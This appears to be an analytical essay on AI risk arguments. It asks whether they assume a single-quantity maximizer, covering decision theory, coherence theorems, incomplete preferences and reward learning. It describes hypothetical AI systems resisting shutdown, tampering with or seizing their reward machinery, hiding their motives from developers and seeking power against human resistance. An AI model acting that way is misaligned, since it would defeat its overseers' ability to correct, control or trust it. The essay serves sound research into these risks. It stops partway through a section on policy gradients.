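# Hidden single-quantity maximizer assumptions in arguments about AI risk

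## What it means to say an agent maximizes one quantity

Many researchers argue that artificial intelligence more capable than people could take control of the world's resources away from humanity. The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer, which Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* describes as an agent that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. Such an agent has a use for all the metal, energy and land there is, and no reason to leave any for anyone else. A person, by contrast, can want money badly and still not rob a bank, because they want other things too. Does the argument that AI will seize resources apply only to an AI that wants one thing, or also to an AI that wants several?

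The claim that an agent maximizes one quantity is vague in two ways. Writers on AI risk speak of an AI maximizing its utility, its reward or its satisfaction, sometimes as if these were the same quantity. "Maximizes" also has at least three senses.

### Utility, reward and felt satisfaction

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot. After each practice run, software gives the robot ten points if its camera recorded a parcel on the right doorstep and subtracts one point for every minute of delay. A learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's neural network so that the robot becomes more likely to repeat what it did on high-scoring runs. The score is the *reward*, the number that a training process gives to behaviour and uses to adjust the model. When training ends, the company switches the scoring software off, and the robot keeps delivering parcels without receiving any reward.

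A *utility function* is a rule that assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An observer could write one for the finished robot by watching what it picks, even if the robot doesn't contain these numbers anywhere. If it always chooses a punctual delivery over a late one, and a late one over a lost parcel, the observer could assign those outcomes 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 0, because only the order matters here. When choices involve risk, the gaps between the numbers matter too.

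*Felt satisfaction* is pleasure or relief that the agent experiences. Some philosophers have proposed that it is the only thing anyone ultimately wants. We can't tell from the score log or the observer's table of preferences whether the robot feels anything when a parcel arrives. A related term, *valence*, means how good or bad a state is for the system that has it, whether or not the state is conscious.

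Reward, utility and pleasure can differ. Suppose the robot is back in training and can either deliver a parcel to a house where the camera will fail to record it, or point the camera at a picture of a parcel on the right doorstep. The picture earns more reward. If the robot consistently delivers the parcel anyway, its utility function ranks delivery higher even though delivery earns less reward. Either choice might come with pleasure or with none.

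Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, draws a similar distinction for people in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This guess is only about pleasure, which Turner doubts is the same thing as the brain's learning signal.

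### Description, selection and aim

If X is any one of these quantities, "the robot maximizes X" may mean that the robot's behaviour fits the formula (*description*), that training favoured X (*selection*), or that the robot acts for the sake of X (*aim*).

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes nearly the same distinctions. It separates the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize, the objective that training uses to choose between systems, and the objective that a trained system may use to choose between actions. Its simplest example is a bottle cap, which behaves as if its objective were to keep water in. A designer chose the cap's shape for that purpose, but the cap has no objective of its own.

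Each reading needs its own test. Describing an agent as maximizing X is wrong if the agent takes an option that scores lower on X when a better one was available and within its abilities. This test works only if someone states X beforehand, because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, one can always write an objective that gives 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to everything else, and by that standard a brick is a perfect maximizer.

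Whether a measure can detect a goal also depends on the setting. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a method that measures how strongly a mouse in a maze pursues cheese by how well the assumption that it is optimizing for cheese predicts its moves. If the maze has no cheese, every route scores the same, so the method cannot distinguish a mouse that is searching for cheese from one that is wandering. Even when there is cheese, the same moves may fit the goal of getting that particular cheese, getting any cheese, or avoiding hunger.

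The claim that training selected for X is about the agent's history, so the evidence for it lies in the training process. The claim is false if training did not favour behaviour that produced more X over behaviour that produced less. If the company's software had ignored delays and quick runs had scored no better than slow ones, training would not have selected for speed, however fast the finished robot was. Such a claim can be true for many different values of X at once. As TurnTrout notes, if an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects exactly as strongly as it favours reward.

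To test whether an agent aims at X, an experimenter has to separate X from the things that accompanied it in training and see which the agent pursues. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. The experimenter then moves it to mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If it heads for the red objects, it was not aiming at doors.

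TurnTrout's test for reward has the same form. An agent counts as a reward optimizer only if it reliably picks the reward over the completed task when it can't have both. The robot with the picture of a doorstep faces that choice. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a version for language models, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that seeks reward takes the offer, even knowing that the developers will then try to remove the tendency before release, whereas a model that wants to keep its influence after release tries not to reveal its motives.

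Such tests can give wrong results because an agent may misunderstand the choice, or may suspect a test and behave well as a means to something else. Researchers also disagree about what an aim is. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches through options using an objective represented inside it, while Turner's definition requires only a reliable pattern of choice. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because a more finely specified goal can always fit the same evidence. This is a good reason to doubt that any series of choices will identify a single aim, but a weaker reason to give up testing, because an experiment can still rule out particular aims. For example, an agent that can recognize a blue door but walks past it to a red cushion is not trying to reach doors.

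### How a premise disappears

One short argument has two premises. The first is that training makes an AI maximize reward. The second is that an agent that maximizes reward will seize the machinery that issues the reward and guard it against people. The conclusion is that a trained AI will seize the machinery.

The first sentence is plausible as a claim about selection, but the second is plausible only as a claim about aim. Using "maximize" for both hides the premise that connects them, which is that training which selects for X produces agents that aim at X. TurnTrout's counterexample is evolution, which selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of its genes an organism leaves through itself and its relatives). Yet people mostly do not aim at that, and many decide to have no children.

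One counterexample shows that the step is invalid, but the conclusion could still be true, since some kinds of training might produce an agent that aims at reward. In a note added to the essay in 2025, Turner conceded that a language model could already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement training starts, and that the training could strengthen them.

Selection does not determine a model's aim, because quite different aims can earn the same score. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists some candidates. One model might want reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Another might want long-term power and collect reward to get through training. A third might have a patchwork of narrow motives, such as pleasing the user and passing the tests on its code, that together happen to score well. These models could behave identically in training but differently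 afterwards.

It is also easy to mistake a description of an agent for its aim. An economist can describe an agent as maximizing utility if its preferences are orderly enough. Picturing that agent as greedy for more and more utility requires an unstated premise, that the agent is pursuing the number in the description. The word "reward" adds to the confusion because rewards are pleasant in ordinary English, so an AI trained on reward starts to sound like an AI that craves a feeling.

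### Maximizers, satisficers and drives

A *single-quantity maximizer* is an agent that always picks the option it expects to score highest on one number. It can be wrong about what will happen, and it can care about several things. For example, a robot that gains ten points for each parcel it delivers and loses fifty for each pedestrian it bumps is a single-quantity maximizer if it always picks the option with the highest expected total. Maximizing one quantity is therefore different from wanting only one thing, but arguments about AI risk often use the same phrases for both.

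*Satisficing* means stopping at an option that is good enough. It is easy to confuse with maximizing a quantity that has an upper limit. Suppose a robot's utility is 1 if twenty parcels arrive by six o'clock and 0 otherwise. Its ordinary plan succeeds with probability 0.99. A second plan, which blocks the street to all other traffic, succeeds with probability 0.999. Expected utility equals the probability of success, so a maximizer blocks the street. A satisficer that accepts any plan with an expected utility above 0.95 can stop at the ordinary plan.

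An *ultimate* desire is for something wanted for itself, and an *instrumental* desire is for something wanted only as a means. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of drivers, who have all sorts of destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for itself with what they believe will help them get it. If a company gives its delivery robot points for a full battery because charged robots deliver more, training favours charging as well as delivering.

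A *drive* is a source of motivation with its own object, which can conflict with others in the same agent. A robot might have one drive to deliver and another to keep clear of pedestrians. If the two always trade off at the same rate, a single number may describe the robot well. If the winner depends on what the robot has just seen, one fixed ranking of outcomes may not fit its choices at all. (Shard theory, an account of how trained networks come to have values, gives the name *shards* to learned influences that become active in certain contexts.)

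### The standard argument and its possible gaps

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduces the usual case for catastrophe to three claims: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be bad by human standards, and the future will then very likely be bad. *The Problem*, an introduction by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supplies the intermediate steps. MIRI expects human extinction if developers build superhuman AI with present methods.

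1. Companies will build AI systems more capable than people, and these systems will be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are useful.
2. Their goals will differ from what people want, because nobody knows how to make training instil a chosen goal.
3. Resources, continued operation and freedom from interference help with almost any goal (the thesis of instrumental convergence).
4. The systems will therefore pursue these things, against human resistance if necessary.
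5. Since they are more capable, they will succeed, and people will lose control of the future.

The word "goal-directed" in step 1 may imply a single quantity. Grace argues that utility maximization is a form of goal-directedness strong enough to make most goals deadly, but that weaker forms may not be. Her example is a machine built from a huge number of if-then reflexes, which might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. MIRI's definition requires only that an AI persistently change the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. It mentions no number and explicitly does not require human-like desires or emotions. But MIRI's model case is Stockfish, a chess program that pursues only victory.

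Step 2 risks inferring what a system aims at from what it was selected for. MIRI avoids the crude form of this inference because it argues that AIs will not end up pursuing the objectives people train them on. Like Turner, it appeals to evolution, noting that humans came to like sugar and fat instead of caring about genetic fitness. But the step still assumes that training produces some stable aim, and that this aim governs what the system does across very different situations.

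The move from step 3 to step 4 looks the most open to challenge. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that power would help an agent reach a goal from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Thorstad uses the example of robbing a bank. The money would be useful to him, but he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. An agent that maximizes only money has no reason against the robbery except the risk of failure. Whether an agent with several goals would hold back depends on what the other goals are and how much weight it gives them, and step 3 specifies neither. Step 5 concerns ability and makes no assumption about motives.

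Thorstad works from a more careful version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Its six premises cover the feasibility of powerful AI agents, the incentives to build them, the difficulty of aligning them, their power-seeking, the disempowerment of humanity and the badness of that outcome. None of them mentions utility or maximizing. If the argument needs a single quantity, that assumption is implicit in terms like "agentic" and "power-seeking".

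Critics believe that the pessimists' argument depends on assuming that an AI will maximize one quantity. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, counts the "single, coherent, narrow goal" among the pessimists' most important hidden assumptions. Yudkowsky, in a reply quoted by TheZvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the one-goal AI a teaching device, "just easier to explain" than an AI with a hundred goals. A commenter on *On the adolescence of technology* also defends the pessimists, but accepts that they predict single-minded behaviour and calls this prediction "a carefully argued conclusion".

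## What consistent preferences prove about utility

The usual argument that a capable AI will maximize one number starts from consistent preferences. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money or time for nothing, and a capable agent would stop doing that. An agent whose preferences are consistent enough behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. If the argument works, it applies to any capable AI, however its developers built it and whatever they trained it to do.

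Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, brought this reasoning into the debate about AI risk. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that systems able to improve themselves will turn their goals into explicit utility functions and protect those functions from change. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on that paper, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games when it is off, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It will also try to acquire energy and computers because they help it play. Omohundro expects it to become this single-minded because waste creates pressure for correction. Competition between firms or species puts this pressure only on irrational habits that a rival can currently exploit. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for every weakness it might have and remove them all, unless doing so took too many resources.

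Yudkowsky developed the idea in his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He concedes that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation, but argues that people probably couldn't spot a much smarter machine's lapses, so it would still look consistent to us.

Both versions rely on the idea of a *dominated strategy*. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another one that was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers on AI safety use the name *coherence theorems* for results that supposedly show that any agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximizer follows dominated strategies.

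### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about an agent's preferences between lotteries. A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 90% chance that a parcel arrives on time and a 10% chance that it gets lost. The theorem has four axioms.

1. *Completeness.* For any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both hold, it is indifferent.
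2. *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. *Independence.* If the agent prefers X to Y, then for any Z and any probability p between 0 and 1, it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z. (The expression pX + (1 − p)Z means a chance p of getting X and otherwise Z.)
4. *Continuity.* If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

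An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). Here EU is expected utility. If X gives outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

EU(X) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The numbers come from the delivery robot's choices between outcomes and gambles. If the robot prefers an on-time parcel to a late one and a late one to a lost one, we can assign 1 to "on time" and 0 to "lost". We then offer it a choice between a late parcel for certain and a gamble that yields an on-time parcel with probability p and a lost one otherwise, and raise p until the robot is indifferent. If that happens at 0.8, the utility of a late parcel is 0.8. The robot will therefore choose a late parcel over an even gamble between on time and lost, which has an expected utility of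 only 0.5.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 13 and 5. The even gamble is now worth 10 and the late parcel 13, so the robot makes the same choice. This is why, as Yudkowsky remarks, it is meaningless to ask how much utility someone scored over a lifetime. The utility function is a compact way of writing down preferences the agent already has, and the agent need not contain the function itself.

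Yudkowsky's example is a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. He approves every proposal that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every proposal that costs more than $600,000, and no proposal falls in between. An observer can describe him as pricing a life at $510,000 or, equally well, at $590,000, though Robert may find it repugnant even to think of a price.

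Omohundro goes further and expects AIs to store an explicit utility function. He argues that a system planning to rewrite itself needs to spell out its goals so that later versions will keep serving them. That may be right, but it is a separate argument about self-modification. The theorem doesn't support that argument, because it supports only a description of the agent.

Even as a description of preferences, a utility function covers more than anyone can observe. The axioms apply to every pair of lotteries that someone could offer the agent at a single moment. An observer sees only the choices the agent faces, one after another, while its circumstances change.

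### Money pumps

Because none of the four axioms refers to losses, the argument relies on the *money pump* to connect them with competence. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the swap. It starts with C and $30. A trader offers to swap the agent's C for B, then B for A, then A for C, charging a dollar each time. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with C again and $27. After ten rounds it has C and no money. No utility function fits these preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A), which is impossible.

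An agent that foresees all three offers can escape this simple pump. It knows that if it buys A at the second step, it will then swap A for C, and it would rather keep B. So it stops after one trade, having paid a dollar for something it prefers to what it had. A good money pump has to work even on an agent that knows every offer in advance, and philosophers have built more elaborate ones for this purpose.

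Yudkowsky also describes a pump for the independence axiom, based on an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If u is utility and u($0) = 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), which is the same as 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m) and so contradicts the first.

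To turn this into a money pump, someone sets a switch to "$1 million for certain" and announces a coin flip. If it lands heads, you get nothing. If it lands tails, you get whatever the switch is set to. Before the flip, you prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch to "90% chance of $5 million". The coin lands tails. Now you prefer the certain million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. You have spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. You could have saved the second penny by sticking to your original plan, but you would have had to act against your preference after the flip.

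The philosopher Adam Bales points out that the case for continuity is weaker. Someone might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, however small. This violates continuity and may be foolish, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

### An agent that cannot rank two options

Most of the dispute is about completeness. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. The test is to make one option slightly better. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, you will prefer one of them once it has an extra dollar. But if you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make you prefer it. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent with even one gap violates completeness.

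*Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, by Bales, Cohen and Handfield, observes that incomplete preferences occur throughout ordinary life, and that orthodox decision theory treats people who have them as irrational and offers them no other advice.

A gap in an agent's preferences can be dangerous. Suppose the agent prefers the egg plus a dollar (A) to the egg alone (A−), but cannot rank the album (B) against either.

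1. The agent holds A. Someone offers B in exchange. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. The agent holds B. Someone offers A− in exchange. The agent doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may accept again.

It now has the egg alone, when it could have kept the egg and the dollar. Unlike the agent with circular preferences, this agent never had a reason to make the trades, which its preferences only permitted. Thornley's remedy is a rule against taking any option you consider worse than one you have already turned down. The agent gave up A at step 1, so at step 2 it refuses A− and keeps the album. It gives up nothing by refusing, since it doesn't prefer A− to the album.

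The rule never forces an agent to choose against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what options are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose such an agent can keep A now or move on to a choice between B and C. It moves on only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule requires C. That would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred B to C, but then by transitivity C would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have moved on. An agent that lacks the knowledge may still lose out, but Thornley says the fault then lies in its knowledge, not its preferences.

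A drawback of the rule is that the agent must remember what it has turned down. Read literally, the rule also makes the agent look more like a maximizer over time, because each refusal permanently rules out certain later choices. But which choices are ruled out depends on the offers it happens to get, so no one could predict from the rule alone whether the agent will end up with the egg or the album.

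### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley examined the results that writers on AI safety usually cite to show that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and found that none of them proves this.

| Result | Subject | What it establishes about avoidable losses |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Which preferences expected utility can represent | Nothing |
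| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief | An agent can lose for certain if its beliefs violate the probability axioms, whatever its preferences are like |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief | Nothing |
| Complete class theorem | Policies for acting on observations | Policies that don't maximize expected utility are dominated, but only if preferences are already complete and transitive |

Omohundro had also offered a derivation, based on the absence of vulnerabilities. Thornley argues that it fails because it overlooks completeness. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all the axioms, but its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If an agent can safely leave some options unranked, those arguments don't apply to it either.

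A commenter on the essay objected that it sets the bar for a "coherence theorem" too high, and offered a small theorem as a counterexample. Under this theorem, if an agent can name the price it would pay to move from any situation to any other, and no series of trades can pump money out of it, then its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. The commenter agreed that an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences, and that nobody can argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone, since one must first argue that the AI will have goals. By the end they disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had only left an assumption unstated.

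### Would a capable agent fill the gaps?

Even if nothing forces an agent to have complete preferences, training might still produce them, or the agent might find it worthwhile to complete them itself. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued both sides of this question.

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth imagined a pizza buyer made up of a committee of two. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a swap, so the committee won't trade either pizza for the other. No series of trades can leave it with the pizza it started with and less money, yet no utility function over pizza toppings describes it. Wentworth showed that a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. He suggested that human behaviour fits this model better than it fits a single maximizer.

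Four years later, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, withdrew the claim that such a committee wastes nothing. In its example, the two members, John and David, value three toppings differently.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they hold mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With the vetoes, they never trade, and their average scores are 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If both give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5.

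If one offer comes more often than the other, they can keep the bargain fair by randomizing part of it. For example, if the offer of pepperoni comes twice as often, David agrees to give up his veto with probability one half. They then gain anchovy as often as they lose it, and the net effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. Whenever both give up their vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking: pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences have an incentive to become utility maximizers.

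Thornley replied that the contract helps only a short-sighted committee. A committee that looks ahead sees that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, and it makes both trades because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. It doesn't need a contract or a ranking of anchovy to do this. A short-sighted committee does lose out, but it doesn't know that, so it has no reason to change itself.

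The remaining case, which Wentworth and Lorell themselves raise, is an agent that does not look ahead but is shaped by a designer or training process that takes results into account. This seems the most realistic version, since training does adjust a model based on how its choices turned out. But Thornley showed that completing the preferences does not always help even here. Suppose the agent picks A with probability p and otherwise picks B. Half the time, picking B would have led to an improved version of A, and half the time, picking A would have led to an improved version of B. The agent misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p. Giving the agent a preference between A and B reduces missed improvements only if one kind of opportunity is more common than the other. Training might therefore fill the preference gaps that often matter during training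 and leave others alone.

Bales doubts more generally that competition removes every inconsistency. Company boards are under heavy pressure to decide well, and many vote by majority. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. This is the circular pattern that makes a money pump possible, yet such boards survive. Bales explains that a weakness does no harm if nobody exploits it, and that a swindler usually has easier methods, such as lying. Removing the weakness also takes effort that could have gone into making the system better at something else.

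Omohundro's self-improving machine faces a further difficulty if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because any consistent successor must lack one of these preferences. A successor that prefers A to C will pay to replace C with A, which the original machine regards as paying for something worse. Grace adds that attempts to repair circular preferences can fail. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, treat bananas and oranges as equal, prefer oranges to pears and prefer pears to apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples while treating bananas and pears as equal, so its preferences remain circular.

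*AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of Omohundro's forecast, points out that humans are intelligent but certainly not expected utility maximizers. Financial traders come closest, and only while they are at work. The human example is suggestive but not decisive, because people cannot rewrite their own brains as Omohundro expects AIs to rewrite their code.

AIs probably do face pressure toward consistency, and it should be strongest in situations that they meet often or in which others stand to gain from their mistakes. Bales accepts a conclusion of about this strength. How consistent this pressure has already made AIs is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure the consistency of language models' choices. Some researchers would rather counteract the pressure. *The Shutdown Problem*, for instance, proposes training AIs to have incomplete preferences so that they stay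 useful without resisting shutdown.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that even if the argument succeeds and a capable AI does act as if it maximizes expected utility, this would tell us nothing about what it will do. The reason, according to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, is that whatever an agent has done, some utility function ranks it above every alternative.

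The objection also weakens the money pump argument. Grace (2021) compares the pump to travel. If you pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home, the airline hasn't tricked you, because you wanted to visit Paris and come back. Likewise, the agent that paid three dollars to go from C to B to A and back to C might have wanted a turn with each. If we describe the outcomes as "B at noon", "A at one o'clock" and "C at two o'clock", its choices aren't circular.

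A defender of the argument has to decide what counts as an outcome. If outcomes can include times and whole histories, every agent satisfies the axioms and no trade can prove that an agent made a mistake. If outcomes include only what the agent has at the end, the axioms rule out some behavior, but the defender has then assumed that the agent cares about nothing else.

Yudkowsky's examples make assumptions of this kind openly. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, and after three trades she has 5 apples and 1 orange. She has blundered if she wants fruit and doesn't enjoy trading. Making such assumptions is a reasonable answer to Shah when we already know roughly what an agent wants. A hospital that wants to save more children, and could do so with the same money, is making a mistake. But for an AI whose goals are unknown, the argument depends mostly on the assumption about what it wants,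 which has to come from somewhere other than decision theory. Bales reaches the same conclusion and suggests looking at how present systems learn, or at whether simple goals are more likely than complicated ones.

Shah illustrates what the formula leaves out with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One works out which move leads to a win. The other looks up its moves in a giant table, and the two make the same move in every position. Then someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program works out the new best moves, while the second keeps making rows of three. The same utility function described both programs until the rules changed, but only the first was trying to win. Arguments about AI risk are mostly about what an AI will do in situations its developers never tried, so they depend on whether the AI works out which actions lead to its goal, as the first program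 does.

An agent can have a utility function without wanting everything. Grace notes that the function may be easy to satisfy or may concern only the near future.

### Several utility functions at once

Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that even without completeness, a single utility function can give X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y. A higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference, though, because the function also assigns numbers to options that the agent hasn't ranked against each other. For Wentworth's pizza buyer, a function that gives pepperoni 1 and mushroom 2 fits all of the buyer's preferences, and so does a function with those numbers swapped, but each implies a preference between the two that the buyer doesn't have.

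Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) proved a more faithful version. If preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y if and only if

EUᵤ(X) ≥ EUᵤ(Y) for every u in U,

where EUᵤ is expected utility calculated with the function u. In other words, the agent ranks two lotteries only when all the functions agree. If they disagree, there is a gap.

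Two functions are enough for the egg and the album:

| | A (egg and a dollar) | A− (egg alone) | B (album) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| Second function | 100 | 99 | 200 |

Both functions rank A above A−, so the agent prefers A to A−. They differ on whether the album, B, ranks above or below the two versions of the egg, so the agent has no preference between B and either version. Averaging the two functions would turn this agent into a single-quantity maximizer. With equal weights, the album scores 125 and ranks above both versions of the egg. With nine tenths of the weight on the first function, it scores 65 and ranks below both. The agent's preferences don't determine which weights are right.

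The functions in the set need not be parts of the agent, just as Robert's price for a life need not be a thought in his head. An agent with gaps in its preferences may still be harmful. If every function in the set assigns a higher number to having more resources, the agent prefers more resources.

Amartya Sen's objection in *Rational Fools* (1977) applies even to a person whose preferences are complete. Sen complained that economists use one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what ought to happen and actual choices, even though these can differ. If learning that someone is being tortured makes you ill, and you act partly to feel better, Sen calls your motive *sympathy*. If you feel no worse off but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, he calls your motive *commitment*. A person who acts from commitment may knowingly choose the option that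 leaves them worse off.

A utility function could still reproduce that person's choices, but its numbers would not measure how well the person's life is going. One can also define "interests" so that every choice serves them, but then people pursue their interests by definition. Sen proposed using more than one ranking and letting people rank the rankings. Someone who smokes and wishes they didn't enjoy it has a preference about their own preferences, which a single list of their choices cannot show.

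## What training on reward makes an agent want

Decision theory leaves open what a capable AI will want, so anyone who expects such an AI to be dangerous has to get its goals from somewhere else. Training is the obvious place to look. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm adjusts a system so that it does more of what earned reward. If this makes the system want reward for its own sake, then we already know its goal, whatever task the developers had in mind, and the goal is a single number. (Some philosophers reason the same way about people: pleasure reinforces our desires, so pleasure must be what we ultimately want.)

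### An agent that experiments on its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would take control of the process that issues its reward. They imagine a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, software reads the number off the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The number on the box measures exactly what people care about, so nobody has chosen a bad measure.

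The agent's past rewards fit at least two hypotheses, which Michael Cohen calls distal and proximal in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always matched, but the agent can make them differ by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent drops the distal hypothesis and tries to make the camera see a 1.

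Cohen's agent also tries to keep the camera seeing a 1 forever. If more effort could raise the probability from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, the agent would make it. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains that this is bad for us because the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, so it would compete with people for every joule on Earth.

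The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview.

1. A very competent agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias toward the distal hypothesis.
4. The experiment that separates the hypotheses costs little.
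5. Some course of action would give the agent control over its reward, and the agent would find it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The premise that reward is the agent's aim comes from Cohen's definition of a reinforcement learning agent as a program that selects actions in order to maximize reward. Cohen doesn't list this premise separately but builds it into the first assumption, describing the origin of reward as the origin of "that which you're trying to maximize". Such an agent learns what to do by learning what causes reward. If the delivery robot had some other aim, it could discover that a picture of a parcel earns points and still go on delivering parcels, because it would have learned only a fact about a camera.

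Cohen defends the premise by imagining an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it needs to observe something that indicates what counts as success in each game, and the score is the natural candidate. An agent that treats the score as evidence about its goal can also interfere with the score. This is a good argument about agents that must work out new goals as they go from a signal they can see. It applies less well to a system that learned its task during training and no longer receives a score.

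The other assumptions can fail too, and Cohen looks for safe designs by trying to violate them. A chess program probably violates the third, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a computer on Earth that evaluates a chess game. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may violate the fourth, because an experiment would use up much of the time it cares about. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that violates the second. It judges each course of action by the worst prediction among its plausible models, so it avoids anything radically new.

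Telling the agent that the paper trick doesn't count is less promising. If a supervisor cancels a reward by pressing a button, the proximal hypothesis becomes "reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which still fits everything the agent has observed.

### What one training update does

Whether real training produces Cohen's kind of agent depends on how a reward changes the agent. *Policy gradient* methods are the simplest case. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in a given situation. Here the policy stores a number called a *logit* for each action, and an action's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit.

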